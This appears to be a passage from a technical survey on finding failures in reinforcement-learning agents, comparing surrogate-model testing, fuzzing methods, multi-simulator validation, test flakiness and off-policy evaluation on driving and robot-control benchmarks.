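DreamTest came first in every task, by 97%, 12% and 39%, although its lead on the humanoid was not statistically significant. Its parking result was nearly nine times that of a random ranking but still far from perfect.

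Each method then proposed 50 tests to run in the simulator. With ten world models whose scores were averaged, and the best of three search methods for each task, DreamTest found these numbers of new failures:

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate and search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The humanoid difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The best search also varied by task, and a tester would not know in advance which to choose. Hill climbing was best for parking. Ranking, which scores 3,000 random configurations and runs the top 50, was best on DonkeyCar and about as good as the other searches on the humanoid. In parking, ranking found only 6.6 new failures. The genetic algorithm found 10.1 there, fewer than the 11.2 it found with Indago's classifier. With a single world model,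 DreamTest's best results fell to 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7, though these were still the highest averages among single surrogates.

The saving over random testing is hard to judge on DonkeyCar because the right baseline is unclear. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of the rerun configurations, so 50 random roads of the same kind should produce about six failures. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on average. *DreamTest* does not explain this gap. The roads in the log may have been harder than those drawn for the random tests. DreamTest found at least 17 times as many failures as the random tests did, but only twice as many as the 12.8% rate would produce. Against that rate, the other surrogates did hardly better than chance when used for ranking.

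The researchers also grouped the new failures by how the agent behaved. They varied the number of groups from 2 to 40, because a single number could have favoured one method. With ranking, DreamTest's failures fell into the most groups for almost every number tested. The main exception was the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, whose few new failures covered only 1.1 groups on average, compared with 4.8 for ranking. One possible reason is that an accurate surrogate keeps the search close to a known failure, while the errors of a less accurate one let the search move away and find different failures.

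### Configurations unlike those in the log

A surrogate is most useful if it can predict failures in situations the log does not cover. DreamTest uses five test sets to check this: parking tasks with target bays absent from training, parking tasks with starting positions outside the usual range, two sets of humanoid tasks that start at unusual torso heights, and unusually winding roads.

DreamTest had the highest average area under the precision–recall curve on all five sets. Its largest lead was 145%, on the unusual parking positions, where it scored 0.203 and the next best surrogate scored 0.083. It led by 44% on the winding roads and by 29% on the larger humanoid set, which contained the most unusual fifth of starts. Its leads on the unfamiliar bays and the most extreme humanoid starts were not statistically significant.

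The unfamiliar bays are a stricter test than the humanoid starts. The researchers took the humanoid starts from an ordinary random pool, keeping the 20% or 5% with the most unusual torso heights, so similar starts could have occurred in training. No surrogate did well on the unfamiliar bays. Given one failing and one passing configuration drawn at random from that set, DreamTest ranks the failing one higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

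### Whether the imagined episode helps

DreamTest learns from more data than its competitors, which could explain its lead even if imagining episodes did not help. To test this, the researchers kept the trained model but predicted failure directly from its representation of the configuration, without imagining an episode. The area under the precision–recall curve, measured here with the original labels, fell from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in parking, but barely changed on the humanoid, from 0.210 to 0.205. The humanoid's starting pose and speed may largely determine whether it falls, whereas a car's result depends on many later decisions.

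The predictions also got worse in all three tasks when the method stopped the imagined episodes halfway, imagined one episode per configuration instead of several, or replaced the weighted score with the average, highest or last failure prediction.

The imagined episodes match real ones only loosely. After 30 steps, the error in the predicted humanoid observations was 0.48 in standardised units, only slightly less than the 0.53 from always predicting the average recorded episode. On DonkeyCar, an imagined car sometimes kept driving past the point where the real one crashed. Such errors matter less when the model only has to rank tests for a simulator to check. A learned model that replaced the simulator entirely would have to be much more accurate, because nothing would correct its mistakes.

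### The runs that a surrogate does not remove

DreamTest confirms every failure in the simulator before reporting it, so the surrogate's accuracy affects how many runs are wasted but not whether the reported failures are real. DreamTest can still miss failures, because the agent may fail a test that the surrogate scored low. If the surrogate's training data contains nothing like a particular failure, the surrogate may keep rejecting the tests that would reveal it.

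The confirming runs are only a small part of the total. The DreamTest logs contain about 5,100 parking episodes, 12,000 humanoid episodes and 5,800 DonkeyCar episodes. A developer needs no extra runs to get this data if training has already produced the episodes and someone saved the details of every step. A tester who bought the agent without its log would have to generate new data. The parking log contains 132 failures, and collecting that many from a finished agent that fails 1.4% of the time would take about 9,400 runs. The tester would then have already found 132 failures through random testing.

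The surrogate also takes time to train. One world model takes about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, so training ten in succession takes between 3.3 and 10 hours. *DreamTest* reports failures per simulator run, not per hour. At a failure rate of 1.4%, random testing would need about 1,040 parking runs to find as many failures as DreamTest did (14.5). This would take nearly six hours at 20 seconds per run, but only 35 minutes at two seconds per run, compared with 3.3 hours to train the ten parking models. Random testing is therefore likely to be quicker on a fast simulator, unless the developer can reuse the surrogate many times.

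Fifty one-minute tests on a physical robot take less than an hour, so developers can feasibly confirm the surrogate's proposals there. But recording a log the size of the parking log would take about 85 hours on the same robot, and the robot would fail repeatedly during that time. Most developers would therefore record the log in a simulator, and the surrogate would learn which situations make the agent fail in simulation.

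## How the fuzzing methods compare on equal budgets

A method that spends more time choosing each test runs fewer tests per hour, so it can outperform other methods when all get the same number of tests but fall behind when all get the same amount of time. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison with equal time. They ran five methods and random testing for 12 hours each on the same hardware, and repeated every run five times. The five methods were MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, diffusion-based generation and quality-diversity search, which looks for failures in which the agent behaves in different ways.

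A test consists of two numbers in Mountain Car, 15 in BipedalWalker and 66 in the driving simulator CARLA, where they set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. In 1,000 random tests, the Mountain Car agent failed 1.1% of the time, the BipedalWalker agent 1.6% and the CARLA agent 7.2%. Random testing looks better when the agent is less reliable, and these agents failed much more often than the four that Lin and colleagues tested, which had failure rates below 0.3%.

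### What the validity check discards

There is no simple rule for telling whether 66 settings in CARLA describe a possible drive, so Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained agent passed the same test. For each task, they picked the most reliable agent available as the second agent. In random tests, these agents never failed in Mountain Car or BipedalWalker, and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA.

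The check uses only one other agent, so it can discard solvable tests along with impossible ones. In CARLA, if the two agents failed independently, the check would discard about 2.5% of the tested agent's failures in random tests. If the tested agent also failed every test that the second agent failed, the check would discard about 35%. Guided methods probably lose more failures than random testing does, because they steer toward difficult tests, which the second agent is also more likely to fail.

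The check can also accept failures that were only bad luck. CARLA's traffic is partly random, so the second agent may pass simply because it met easier traffic.

In Mountain Car, the fuzzers could change the car's position but not its speed. Kang and colleagues wanted to avoid invalid starts, such as a car at rest at the bottom of the valley. But Lin and colleagues treated almost the same start as the hardest valid one and confirmed that an agent can solve it.

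### Tests run and failures found

The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Method | Mountain Car: tests | Failures | BipedalWalker: tests | Failures | CARLA: tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 444,764 | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 359,301 | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 |
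| Diffusion-based generation | 247,001 | 1,210 | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 7,413 | 97 | 2,067 | 77 |
| Quality-diversity search | 453,012 | 5,455 | 131,919 | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks. In CARLA, it came fourth, behind MDPFuzz, quality-diversity search and diffusion-based generation.

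Simulator speed explains much of this. Random testing took about 0.07 seconds per test in Mountain Car, 0.10 in BipedalWalker and 18 in CARLA. Taking an extra tenth of a second to choose each test would more than halve the number of tests run in Mountain Car but barely change it in CARLA. All six methods ran between about 1,900 and 2,400 tests in CARLA, so their ranking there depends almost entirely on how well they chose tests.

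In Mountain Car, 1.31% of MDPFuzz's tests failed, compared with 0.91% of random tests. But random testing ran 40% more tests, so MDPFuzz found only 2% more failures, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

The trade-off is even clearer on BipedalWalker. Quality-diversity search had the highest failure rate, at 5.56% of its tests, compared with 3.32% for MDPFuzz and 1.81% for random testing, but it found fewer failures than either because it ran so few tests. If the simulator had allowed each method only 2,000 tests, these rates would give about 111 failures for quality-diversity search, 66 for MDPFuzz and 36 for random testing. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over much longer runs, but it would put random testing last of the three instead of second.

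Random testing's second place also depends on the length of the run. Kang and colleagues measured the area under each method's curve of failures against time, which is larger when the method finds failures early. In BipedalWalker, this area was about 54,300 for quality-diversity search and 48,400 for random testing, although random testing found more failures by the end. A tester who stopped after a few hours would probably have done better with quality-diversity search.

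### Why three of the methods did badly on fast simulators

CureFuzz and diffusion-based generation spend time training neural networks, and SeqDivFuzz spends it comparing runs. Random testing uses that time for more tests.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early, because they discard seed tests so readily that they ran out of them within four hours in Mountain Car and eight in BipedalWalker. Each of CureFuzz's five BipedalWalker runs began with 1,000 seed tests and ended with exactly 1,000 failures, which suggests that it dropped every seed test after one failure. The early stop explains only part of the gap. If CureFuzz had continued at the same rate for all 12 hours in Mountain Car, it would have found roughly 3,100 failures, still far fewer than random testing.

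Another measure, iterations per failure, makes diffusion-based generation look worse than it was. Kang and colleagues report that it needed nearly 1,000 iterations per failure in Mountain Car, compared with about one for MDPFuzz. But MDPFuzz ran about 76 tests for every failure it found there, so its figure must count the successive changes that led to a failing test, not all the tests it ran. Diffusion-based generation needed about 204 tests per failure in Mountain Car and about 13 in CARLA, slightly fewer than the 15 for random testing in CARLA.

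### Which version of MDPFuzz won

The replicability study found that MDPFuzz's novelty measure slowed it down without helping, so Kang and colleagues used an updated version. They attribute its success to its light computation. It ran 359,301 tests on BipedalWalker in 12 hours, while Pang and colleagues' original ran 6,602 altered tests in the same time. In CARLA, the updated version ran fewer tests than the original. Faster hardware can't explain the increase on BipedalWalker, because it would have helped in CARLA too. The updated version must have dropped the mixture models or made them much faster to compute. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for the basic fuzzing loop than for the novelty measure.

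The mixture models can be very slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that even in CARLA, the fuzzer without them ran as many tests in 16 hours as MDPFuzz ran in 24. For the humanoid, Lin and colleagues measured about 553 seconds of analysis per test. At that rate, filling the pool with 2,000 tests would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched the mixture models off.

They also measured the search for a first failure in both tests and seconds, and the two measures sometimes ranked the methods differently. In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed far fewer tests than Prior Random Testing once its pool was full, but it took 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 for Prior Random Testing. In Cart Pole, MDPFuzz took 466 seconds and random testing took 15. A random Mountain Car test took less than 5 milliseconds on their machine, about a fifteenth of the time it took Kang and colleagues, so a ranking by running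 time also depends on the computer and the agent's network.

### How far to trust the CARLA ranking

In CARLA, the number of failures that MDPFuzz and quality-diversity search found varied greatly from run to run. MDPFuzz averaged 291 failures with a standard deviation of about 160, so a tester who ran it once could easily have found 130 failures or 450. Quality-diversity search averaged 195, with a standard deviation of about 133. Random testing varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 7.

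With only five runs, this much variation makes the comparisons very uncertain. MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is large but less than twice its standard error, and the lead of quality-diversity search could easily be due to chance. Diffusion-based generation provides the firmest evidence that guidance helps in CARLA, because it consistently found more failures than random testing, though only 20% more.

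MDPFuzz ranks ahead of every other method in the study's significance tests, but each method receives a single grade for all three tasks. The tests could not have shown a significant difference on CARLA alone at the usual 0.05 threshold, because the test that Kang and colleagues used, in its usual two-sided form, cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625 from five pairs of runs.

### Counting kinds of failure

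A method that finds 291 failures may have found the same crash 291 times, so a tester also needs a way to decide whether two failures are the same kind.

To measure how diverse the failures were, Kang and colleagues used a procedure from Bartlett and colleagues that reduces each failure to a few numbers capturing most of the differences between failures, then groups similar failures. Input diversity is the number of groups among the configurations that made the agent fail, and output diversity is the number of groups among the agent's movements in those runs.

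The procedure chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when failures lie close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. It accepts a larger number of groups only if the score rises by at least 20%. For example, if dividing the failures into two groups scores 0.5, a division into more groups must score at least 0.6. This rule prevents small random improvements in the score from creating new groups, but it can also hide real groups. If two groups already give a score of 0.85, no larger number can qualify, because the score would have to exceed 1.

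| Method | BipedalWalker: input | BipedalWalker: output | CARLA: input | CARLA: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion-based generation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In Mountain Car, every method had an output diversity of 2.0. The silhouette score is undefined for a single group, so 2.0 is probably the lowest possible result, and the failures may all be of one kind.

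No method led on every measure. MDPFuzz found the most failures in CARLA but had the lowest output diversity there. SeqDivFuzz's reputation for variety is based mainly on its inputs. According to the study's text, it had the most varied behaviour on BipedalWalker, but in the table its score of 8.0 is for input diversity, and its output diversity is the minimum of 2.0. No difference in input diversity between methods was statistically significant.

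Random testing has low input diversity in CARLA even though it samples from the whole range of configurations. This is probably because the diversity score is based on the number of clusters, and evenly scattered inputs don't form any. A fuzzer that makes many small changes to a few seed tests produces distinct clusters and gets a higher score.

Lin and colleagues instead used a measure that gives higher scores to evenly spread tests. They estimated the entropy of each method's tests from the distance between each test and its k-th nearest neighbour, usually with k set to 10. By this measure, random testing was more diverse than MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, diffusion-based generation and quality-diversity search on all four of their tasks. But the measure covers all the tests, not just the failures, and it can depend heavily on k. On the humanoid, MDPFuzz scored −40 with k = 5, 2 with k = 10 and 15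 with k = 20, while random testing stayed between 14 and 15. This pattern would be expected if MDPFuzz's tests came in small groups of near copies.

Biagiola and Tonella pooled the failures from all methods before grouping them, so that all methods were compared using the same groups. They then measured how many groups each method reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them. Measuring evenness is useful because a method with 97 failures in one group and one in each of three others reaches four groups, the same number as a method with 25 failures in each.

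It is harder to check whether the groups correspond to different faults. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker failures from two groups. In one group, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards; in the other, it tipped back and could not recover. This is some evidence that the two groups reflect different faults, but four examples can't show that the other groups do too.

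### Almost no failures in common

On all three tasks, the methods found failures in configurations that hardly overlapped. Kang and colleagues conclude that each method explores a different region and misses failures that others find. They recommend combining methods, for example MDPFuzz with quality-diversity search.

Low overlap between the failures that two methods find is weak evidence for combining them, though combining them may well be sensible. In Mazouni and colleagues' version of BipedalWalker, a course is defined by 15 numbers that each select one of four ground types, which gives about a billion possible courses. If the agent fails on 1.8% of them, there are about 19 million failures. Two runs of random testing that each found 8,000 would have only about three in common, even though they used the same method. It would be better to test whether two methods overlap less than two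 runs of one method.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the failures found by different methods have a lot in common. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise BipedalWalker failures from the last 25 steps before the fall. A classifier trained on one method's failures was between 93% and 100% accurate on the other methods' data, compared with 70% for always predicting a pass. But the passing examples came from random moments in successful runs, so the classifiers may simply have learned to recognise a falling robot.

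### Repairing an agent with the failures

Kang and colleagues also used each method's failures to repair the BipedalWalker agent. For each repair, they mixed 10,000 recorded steps from failed runs with 90,000 ordinary ones. They made each step from a failed run ten times as likely to be drawn, so just over half of the training examples came from failed runs. They then ran all six methods on each repaired agent for another 12 hours. The table shows how the number of failures changed for three of the six methods.

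| Source of the failures used for repair | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz | Found by quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −24% | −51% |
| MDPFuzz | −11% | −20% | −59% |
| CureFuzz | +48% | +26% | −58% |
| Diffusion-based generation | +28% | +15% | +3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −18% | −7% | −79% |
| Quality-diversity search | +15% | +31% | −42% |

Quality-diversity search found 42% fewer failures in the agent repaired using its own failures than in the original agent. This was the largest reduction when each repair was tested only by the method that supplied its failures, but four of the other five repairs reduced the failures found by quality-diversity search even more. The 42% therefore reflects that search's sensitivity to any retraining more than the value of its failures. MDPFuzz found 31% more failures in the agent repaired using quality-diversity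 failures than in the original.

Random testing is the most informative test of a repair because it samples the situations that the environment normally produces. Three of the six repairs made the agent worse under random testing. Only the repair based on SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced failures under all six methods, by 2% to 79%, although SeqDivFuzz had supplied the fewest failures.

These percentages may be quite unreliable, because the counts before repair are much lower than those in the main comparison, although both come from 12-hour runs on the same task. Quality-diversity search found 2,418 failures before repair, compared with 7,330 in the main comparison. Random testing found 4,399 against 8,026, and MDPFuzz found 8,952 against 11,945. The study does not explain the difference, which for quality-diversity search is larger than the effect of the repair. If the number of tests per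 hour changed between runs, some of the apparent gains and losses may be unrelated to the agent.

Kang and colleagues also ran the repaired agents on the 1,000 random configurations from the start of the study. The original agent had failed about 16 of them. After the MDPFuzz repair, the agent failed 13, nine of which were regressions, meaning tests it had passed before. The repair had therefore fixed about 12 of the original failures. After the repair that used random testing's failures, the agent failed 26, including 20 regressions. Changes this small could be due to chance, but regressions outnumbered the remaining old failures after every repair. Rerunning only the known failures would have missed nearly all of these regressions.

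### What a failure count says about safety

A single confirmed failure proves that the agent can fail and gives the developer an example to study. The number of failures is less informative than it seems, because Kang and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if either the starting configuration or the agent's path differs. A slightly different start can therefore count as a new failure. The thousands of Mountain Car failures fell into just two groups of behaviour.

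The failure count also doesn't reflect severity. In CARLA, a car that hits something and a car that doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps each count as one failure. A method could therefore rank first by finding many timeouts, even if another method found more collisions.

The count also doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in use. Even random testing's figure of 6.6% in CARLA understates the risk, because the validity check removed crashes that the second agent could not avoid either, and those would matter to a passenger too.

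If 12 hours of random testing had found no failures of any kind, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in about 200,000 episodes in Mountain Car, or less than once in about 800 in CARLA. A guided search that found no failures would not support either claim unless the tester corrected for how the search chose its tests.

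## Whether failures in a simulator are failures in the world

Every failure in Kang and colleagues' comparison occurred in a simulator. They confirmed each one with a second agent, but that agent ran in the same simulator, so the check could not reveal errors in the simulator's physics or images. Such errors can cause false failures, which occur only in the simulator, and missed failures, which would occur in the world but do not occur in the simulator.

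Suppose a tester could run the same 1,000 parking tests in a simulator and on a real car, with these invented results:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulator | 12 | 18 |
| Passes in simulator | 8 | 962 |

A report based on the simulator would list 30 failures, 18 of them false, and would omit 8 of the 20 real failures. A developer who retrained the agent on all 30 would spend most of the effort on problems that a real car doesn't have.

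The overall failure rate does not show either error. The simulator's rate of 3% looks fairly close to the true rate of 2%. With 8 false failures instead of 18, the simulator would give exactly the right rate, even though 40% of its listed failures would be false.

Guided search can increase the number of false failures, since a fuzzer that finds one will try similar tests and may find hundreds more. More simulator time does not help with missed failures, because the agent passes those tests in the simulator however often the search runs them.

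### The same laps in a simulator and on a small car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured both errors with a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. It drove on an 11-metre track, and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car, drove on a simulated track built from a photograph of the real one. Stocco and colleagues matched the two cameras' height, field of view and frame rate.

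The three neural networks tested had learned to stay on the track by imitating a human driver, not by reinforcement learning. Each network had one version trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones. All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

Stocco and colleagues then degraded the camera images during the lap, using 19 effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at five strengths. This gave 285 tests, which they ran once in the simulator and once on the physical car.

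| Result | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

The totals were similar, with 197 failures in the simulator and 206 on the physical car, but the results of individual tests often differed. Of 86 tests that the simulated car passed, the physical car failed 25, or 29%. In 21 of those it left the track and did not recover. Simulated failures were more reliable than simulated passes. The published counts imply that the physical car passed roughly one in ten of the tests that the simulated car failed, though the tables disagree slightly about the number of simulated passes.

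These proportions depend on how hard the tests were. The physical car failed 72% of them, so most simulated failures would have matched a physical one even if the simulator's results had been unrelated to the car's. With an agent that rarely fails, a much larger share of the simulated failures could be false.

Another 36 tests used adversarial images, in which a pattern computed from the network's training data pushes the steering to one side. The simulated car failed 32 of these tests and the physical car failed 22. No attack had a worse result on the physical car than in simulation, so the simulator missed no failures, but 10 of the 32 simulated failures were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images weakens the attacks. They conclude that testers can run such attacks in simulation alone, which is reasonable only if nearly a third of the failures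 can be false alarms.

Stocco and colleagues also report that nearly 60% of tests gave matching results. This figure understates how often the results agreed on whether a test passed or failed. It is based on severity scores that depend on where the car left the track, so two crashes at different bends can count as a mismatch.

In ordinary laps, the simulated and physical cars chose similar steering angles but followed different paths. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Noisier images and the delay between the network's decision and the movement of the wheels may explain this. A low battery also made the physical car drive worse, so Stocco and colleagues recharged it whenever the voltage fell below 11.8 volts.

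Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the simulator. The simulated and physical cars used separately trained versions of each network, which may have had different weaknesses. Chance can also cause disagreement when each test runs only once. If a car fails a test half the time both in simulation and in the physical world, single runs will disagree half the time even if the simulator is perfect. The tests also do not show whether simulated fog resembles real fog, because software added the fog to the images in both cases.

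### Accepting a failure only when simulators agree

Few testers have a digital twin. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) notes that building one can take up to five years, and that companies that test vehicles for others often use general-purpose simulators instead. The choice of simulator can change the result. The paper cites a study in which Borg and colleagues tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators and found safety violations that were inconsistent between them.

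Their own method, called digital siblings, runs the same tests in two general-purpose simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. They used BeamNG, which models a car as masses connected by springs, and Udacity, which treats it as a rigid body. The method has four steps:

1. Search for difficult roads separately in each simulator.
2. Run each simulator's roads in the other one.
3. Group the roads by their number of turns and their sharpest curve, and calculate the proportion of failures in each group for each simulator.
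4. Multiply the two proportions.

If a group of roads never causes a failure in BeamNG but always does in Udacity, its score is 0 × 1 = 0. If half the roads in a group cause failures in each simulator, the score is 0.25. The score is therefore better for ranking groups than for estimating how often the car will fail.

Biagiola and colleagues checked the scores against the simulated Donkey Car. They tested three driving networks with two kinds of image, and the combined score predicted failures better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases. The average area under the precision–recall curve was about 0.60 for the pair, 0.58 for BeamNG and 0.50 for Udacity. Combining the simulators therefore gave little advantage over using BeamNG alone, but it protects testers from relying on Udacity alone when they have no twin to show which simulator is better. Because the reference was itself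 a simulator, the study does not show how well the pair predicts failures of a physical car.

Requiring a failure to occur in two simulators removes false failures but misses more real ones. Suppose the tester in the invented example adds a second simulator with the same error rates, and the two simulators' errors are unrelated. About 7 of the 20 real failures would occur in both simulators, along with fewer than one false failure, so the tester would miss about 13 real failures instead of 8. In practice the errors are probably related, because two simulators may leave out the same details. The second simulator would then remove fewer false failures.

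In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compared simulators during the search itself. Their tool, MultiSim, runs every new road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both, by similar amounts. They then reran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time.

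On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. But a failure from a single simulator had to recur in both of the other two to count as valid, while one from MultiSim had to recur in only one more. If 70% of the single-simulator failures had recurred in each of the other two, independently, 49% would have recurred in both. Much of MultiSim's advantage may therefore come from checking failures in a second simulator, which a tester could also do after an ordinary search. For one of the three driving networks, the best single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair.

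The best pair also depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, the Donkey Car's simulator, 99% of failures were valid for a network called DAVE-2 but only about 26% for another, TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% were valid for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. A tester with only two simulators would not know whether that pair suited the network being tested.

Some disagreements had visible causes. The car steered less sharply in Udacity than in the other simulators, which Sorokin and colleagues think may explain many of the failures that occurred only there. In BeamNG, the car often changed lanes just before the end of the road. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict disagreements, and it predicted them mostly on borderline roads, where the car neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. A search that improves tests through small changes is likely to spend much of its time on such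 roads.

Running an agent in a second simulator can require changing the agent. TCP, a driving model originally trained in CARLA, failed consistently in all three other simulators until Sorokin and colleagues retrained it on data from them. A reinforcement learning agent trained in one simulator may have the same problem. Its failures in another simulator may be caused by unfamiliar images, but if the tester retrains it first, the results apply to a different agent.

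### Different results from the same test

A test is flaky if repeating it unchanged can give a different result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied flaky tests in two open-source driving simulators and five test set-ups. Biagiola and colleagues report that Amini's team found flaky tests were common and could significantly affect the results of randomised testing methods. The team calls a test "hard flaky" if its verdict changes between pass and fail, rather than just the car's path. According to Sorokin and colleagues, the team also trained classifiers to predict from a few runs whether a test is flaky.

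Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which one third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports between 1% and 5%, depending on what counted as a failure. The researchers removed those tests from their dataset, which makes the remaining data cleaner but may also exclude tests that the agent only just passes or fails.

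Results can vary between runs even with a fixed random seed, because the seed controls only the random draws that the programmers intended. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) as other sources of variation. For example, if the simulator and the agent run as separate processes, a busy computer may deliver the agent's steering command one frame late. Sorokin and colleagues found that BeamNG initially ran at a very low frame rate on one of their computers, and they had to ensure that every simulator produced 20 frames per second.

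If a search runs each test only once, such variation can look like a weakness in the agent. Suppose timing problems make 1% of runs fail, regardless of the test. A search of 5,000 tests would then report about 50 failures, and rerunning those 50 tests would probably reproduce none of the failures. By then, a fuzzer might have used much of its budget on altered copies of those tests.

The error is larger when a search keeps only the most extreme result. MAP-Elites, for example, keeps the test with the lowest reward in each cell of its grid. Suppose 50 tests in one cell have the same average reward, but individual results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest result will typically be about 22 points below the average. The search will keep that test even though it is no harder than the other 49, and may then reject a harder one.

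Flaky tests also make failures harder to simplify. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test, such as individual parked cars, and leaves each part out if the test still fails without it. If the failure occurs in only half of all runs and each removal is tested with a single run, delta debugging will wrongly keep an irrelevant part half the time. The chance of correctly removing ten irrelevant parts in a row is then about one in 1,000.

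Rerunning only the failures takes much less time than repeating every test, and it removes most of the accidental failures. But it usually misses a test that fails 20% of the time, because the first run will probably pass and the tester won't repeat it. A strict standard for the reruns can also discard serious failures. Sorokin and colleagues require a failure to recur in all five reruns, and a car that leaves its lane in 80% of runs on a road has a 33% chance of doing that.

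### Using a simulator to choose physical tests

Supporters of simulation can accept all these errors and still argue that testers have no practical alternative. Physical trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. On this view, a simulator is useful if it helps testers choose cases for a few physical trials, even if its results are unreliable.

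Stocco and colleagues have some evidence for this. They measured each network's uncertainty in simulation by processing the same image many times with random parts of the network switched off, and took wide variation in the predicted steering angle as a sign of uncertainty. They then asked what would have happened if they had repeated on the physical car only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty.

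This rule would have selected 42 of the 86 simulated passes and found 21 of the 25 physical failures. A random choice of 42 would have found about 12. The simulator therefore gave useful information even about tests where its pass result was wrong. But in all four failures that the rule missed, the car left the track and did not recover. The time saved also seems smaller than the roughly 13 hours that Stocco and colleagues report, because skipping 44 tests at their stated average of five minutes each would save less than four hours. The method also requires access to the network's internals.

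This evidence does not cover dangerous tests. Stocco and colleagues could compare the two environments because a small car travelling at no more than 5 km/h can leave its track without harming anyone. For a full-sized car at high speed, a tester has to assume that the simulator produces false failures and misses real ones about as often as in slow, harmless tests. But skidding and collisions involve physics that hardly affects a slow lap, so the simulator could be much less accurate in high-speed tests.

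The networks in these studies also learned by imitation. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator may come to rely on the simulator's errors, which could make its behaviour in the world differ more from its behaviour in the simulator.

A tester who can run only a few physical trials should use some of them on randomly chosen tests that the agent passed in simulation, to estimate how often a simulated pass is wrong. If 29% of simulated passes are wrong, as in the small-car study, 20 random trials are almost certain to include a failure. But if all 20 pass, up to 14% of the simulated passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, or 25 hours at five minutes each.

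## Testing from recorded data and learned simulators

Some agents have no usable simulator. For a policy that recommends drugs to hospital patients, few programs could reproduce a patient's response in enough detail, and no hospital would let an untested policy treat patients to see how often it fails. The hospital does have records of the treatments doctors chose for earlier patients and the results.

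A tester can show the agent each situation in a doctor's records and note which action it chooses. The records include the result of that action only if the doctor took it too.

### Estimating a return from another policy's episodes

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average return of a policy π from episodes recorded under a different policy, the behaviour policy π_b. The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that π would have been more likely to produce:

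J(π) ≈ (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_nG_n) / n,

w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / π_b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / π_b(a_T | s_T)].

Here G is the return of an episode, n is the number of episodes, and π(a | s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. The method needs no simulator because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. But it needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Doctors and drivers don't record these, so the tester may have to estimate them.

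The weights can become extreme. Suppose π takes the recorded action with probability 0.6 at every step of an episode and π_b takes it with probability 0.5. Each ratio is 1.2, and over 50 steps the weight grows to about 9,100. If the ratio is 0.8 at every step instead, the weight is about 0.00001. The formula is correct on average, but a few episodes can determine almost the whole estimate, so another set of records could give a very different answer.

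The problem is worse for an agent that always takes its preferred action, because an episode has zero weight unless every recorded action matches the agent's choice. If the behaviour policy makes the same choice 90% of the time, only about 0.5% of 50-step episodes match at every step. When actions are continuous, as with throttle and steering, exact matches practically never occur.

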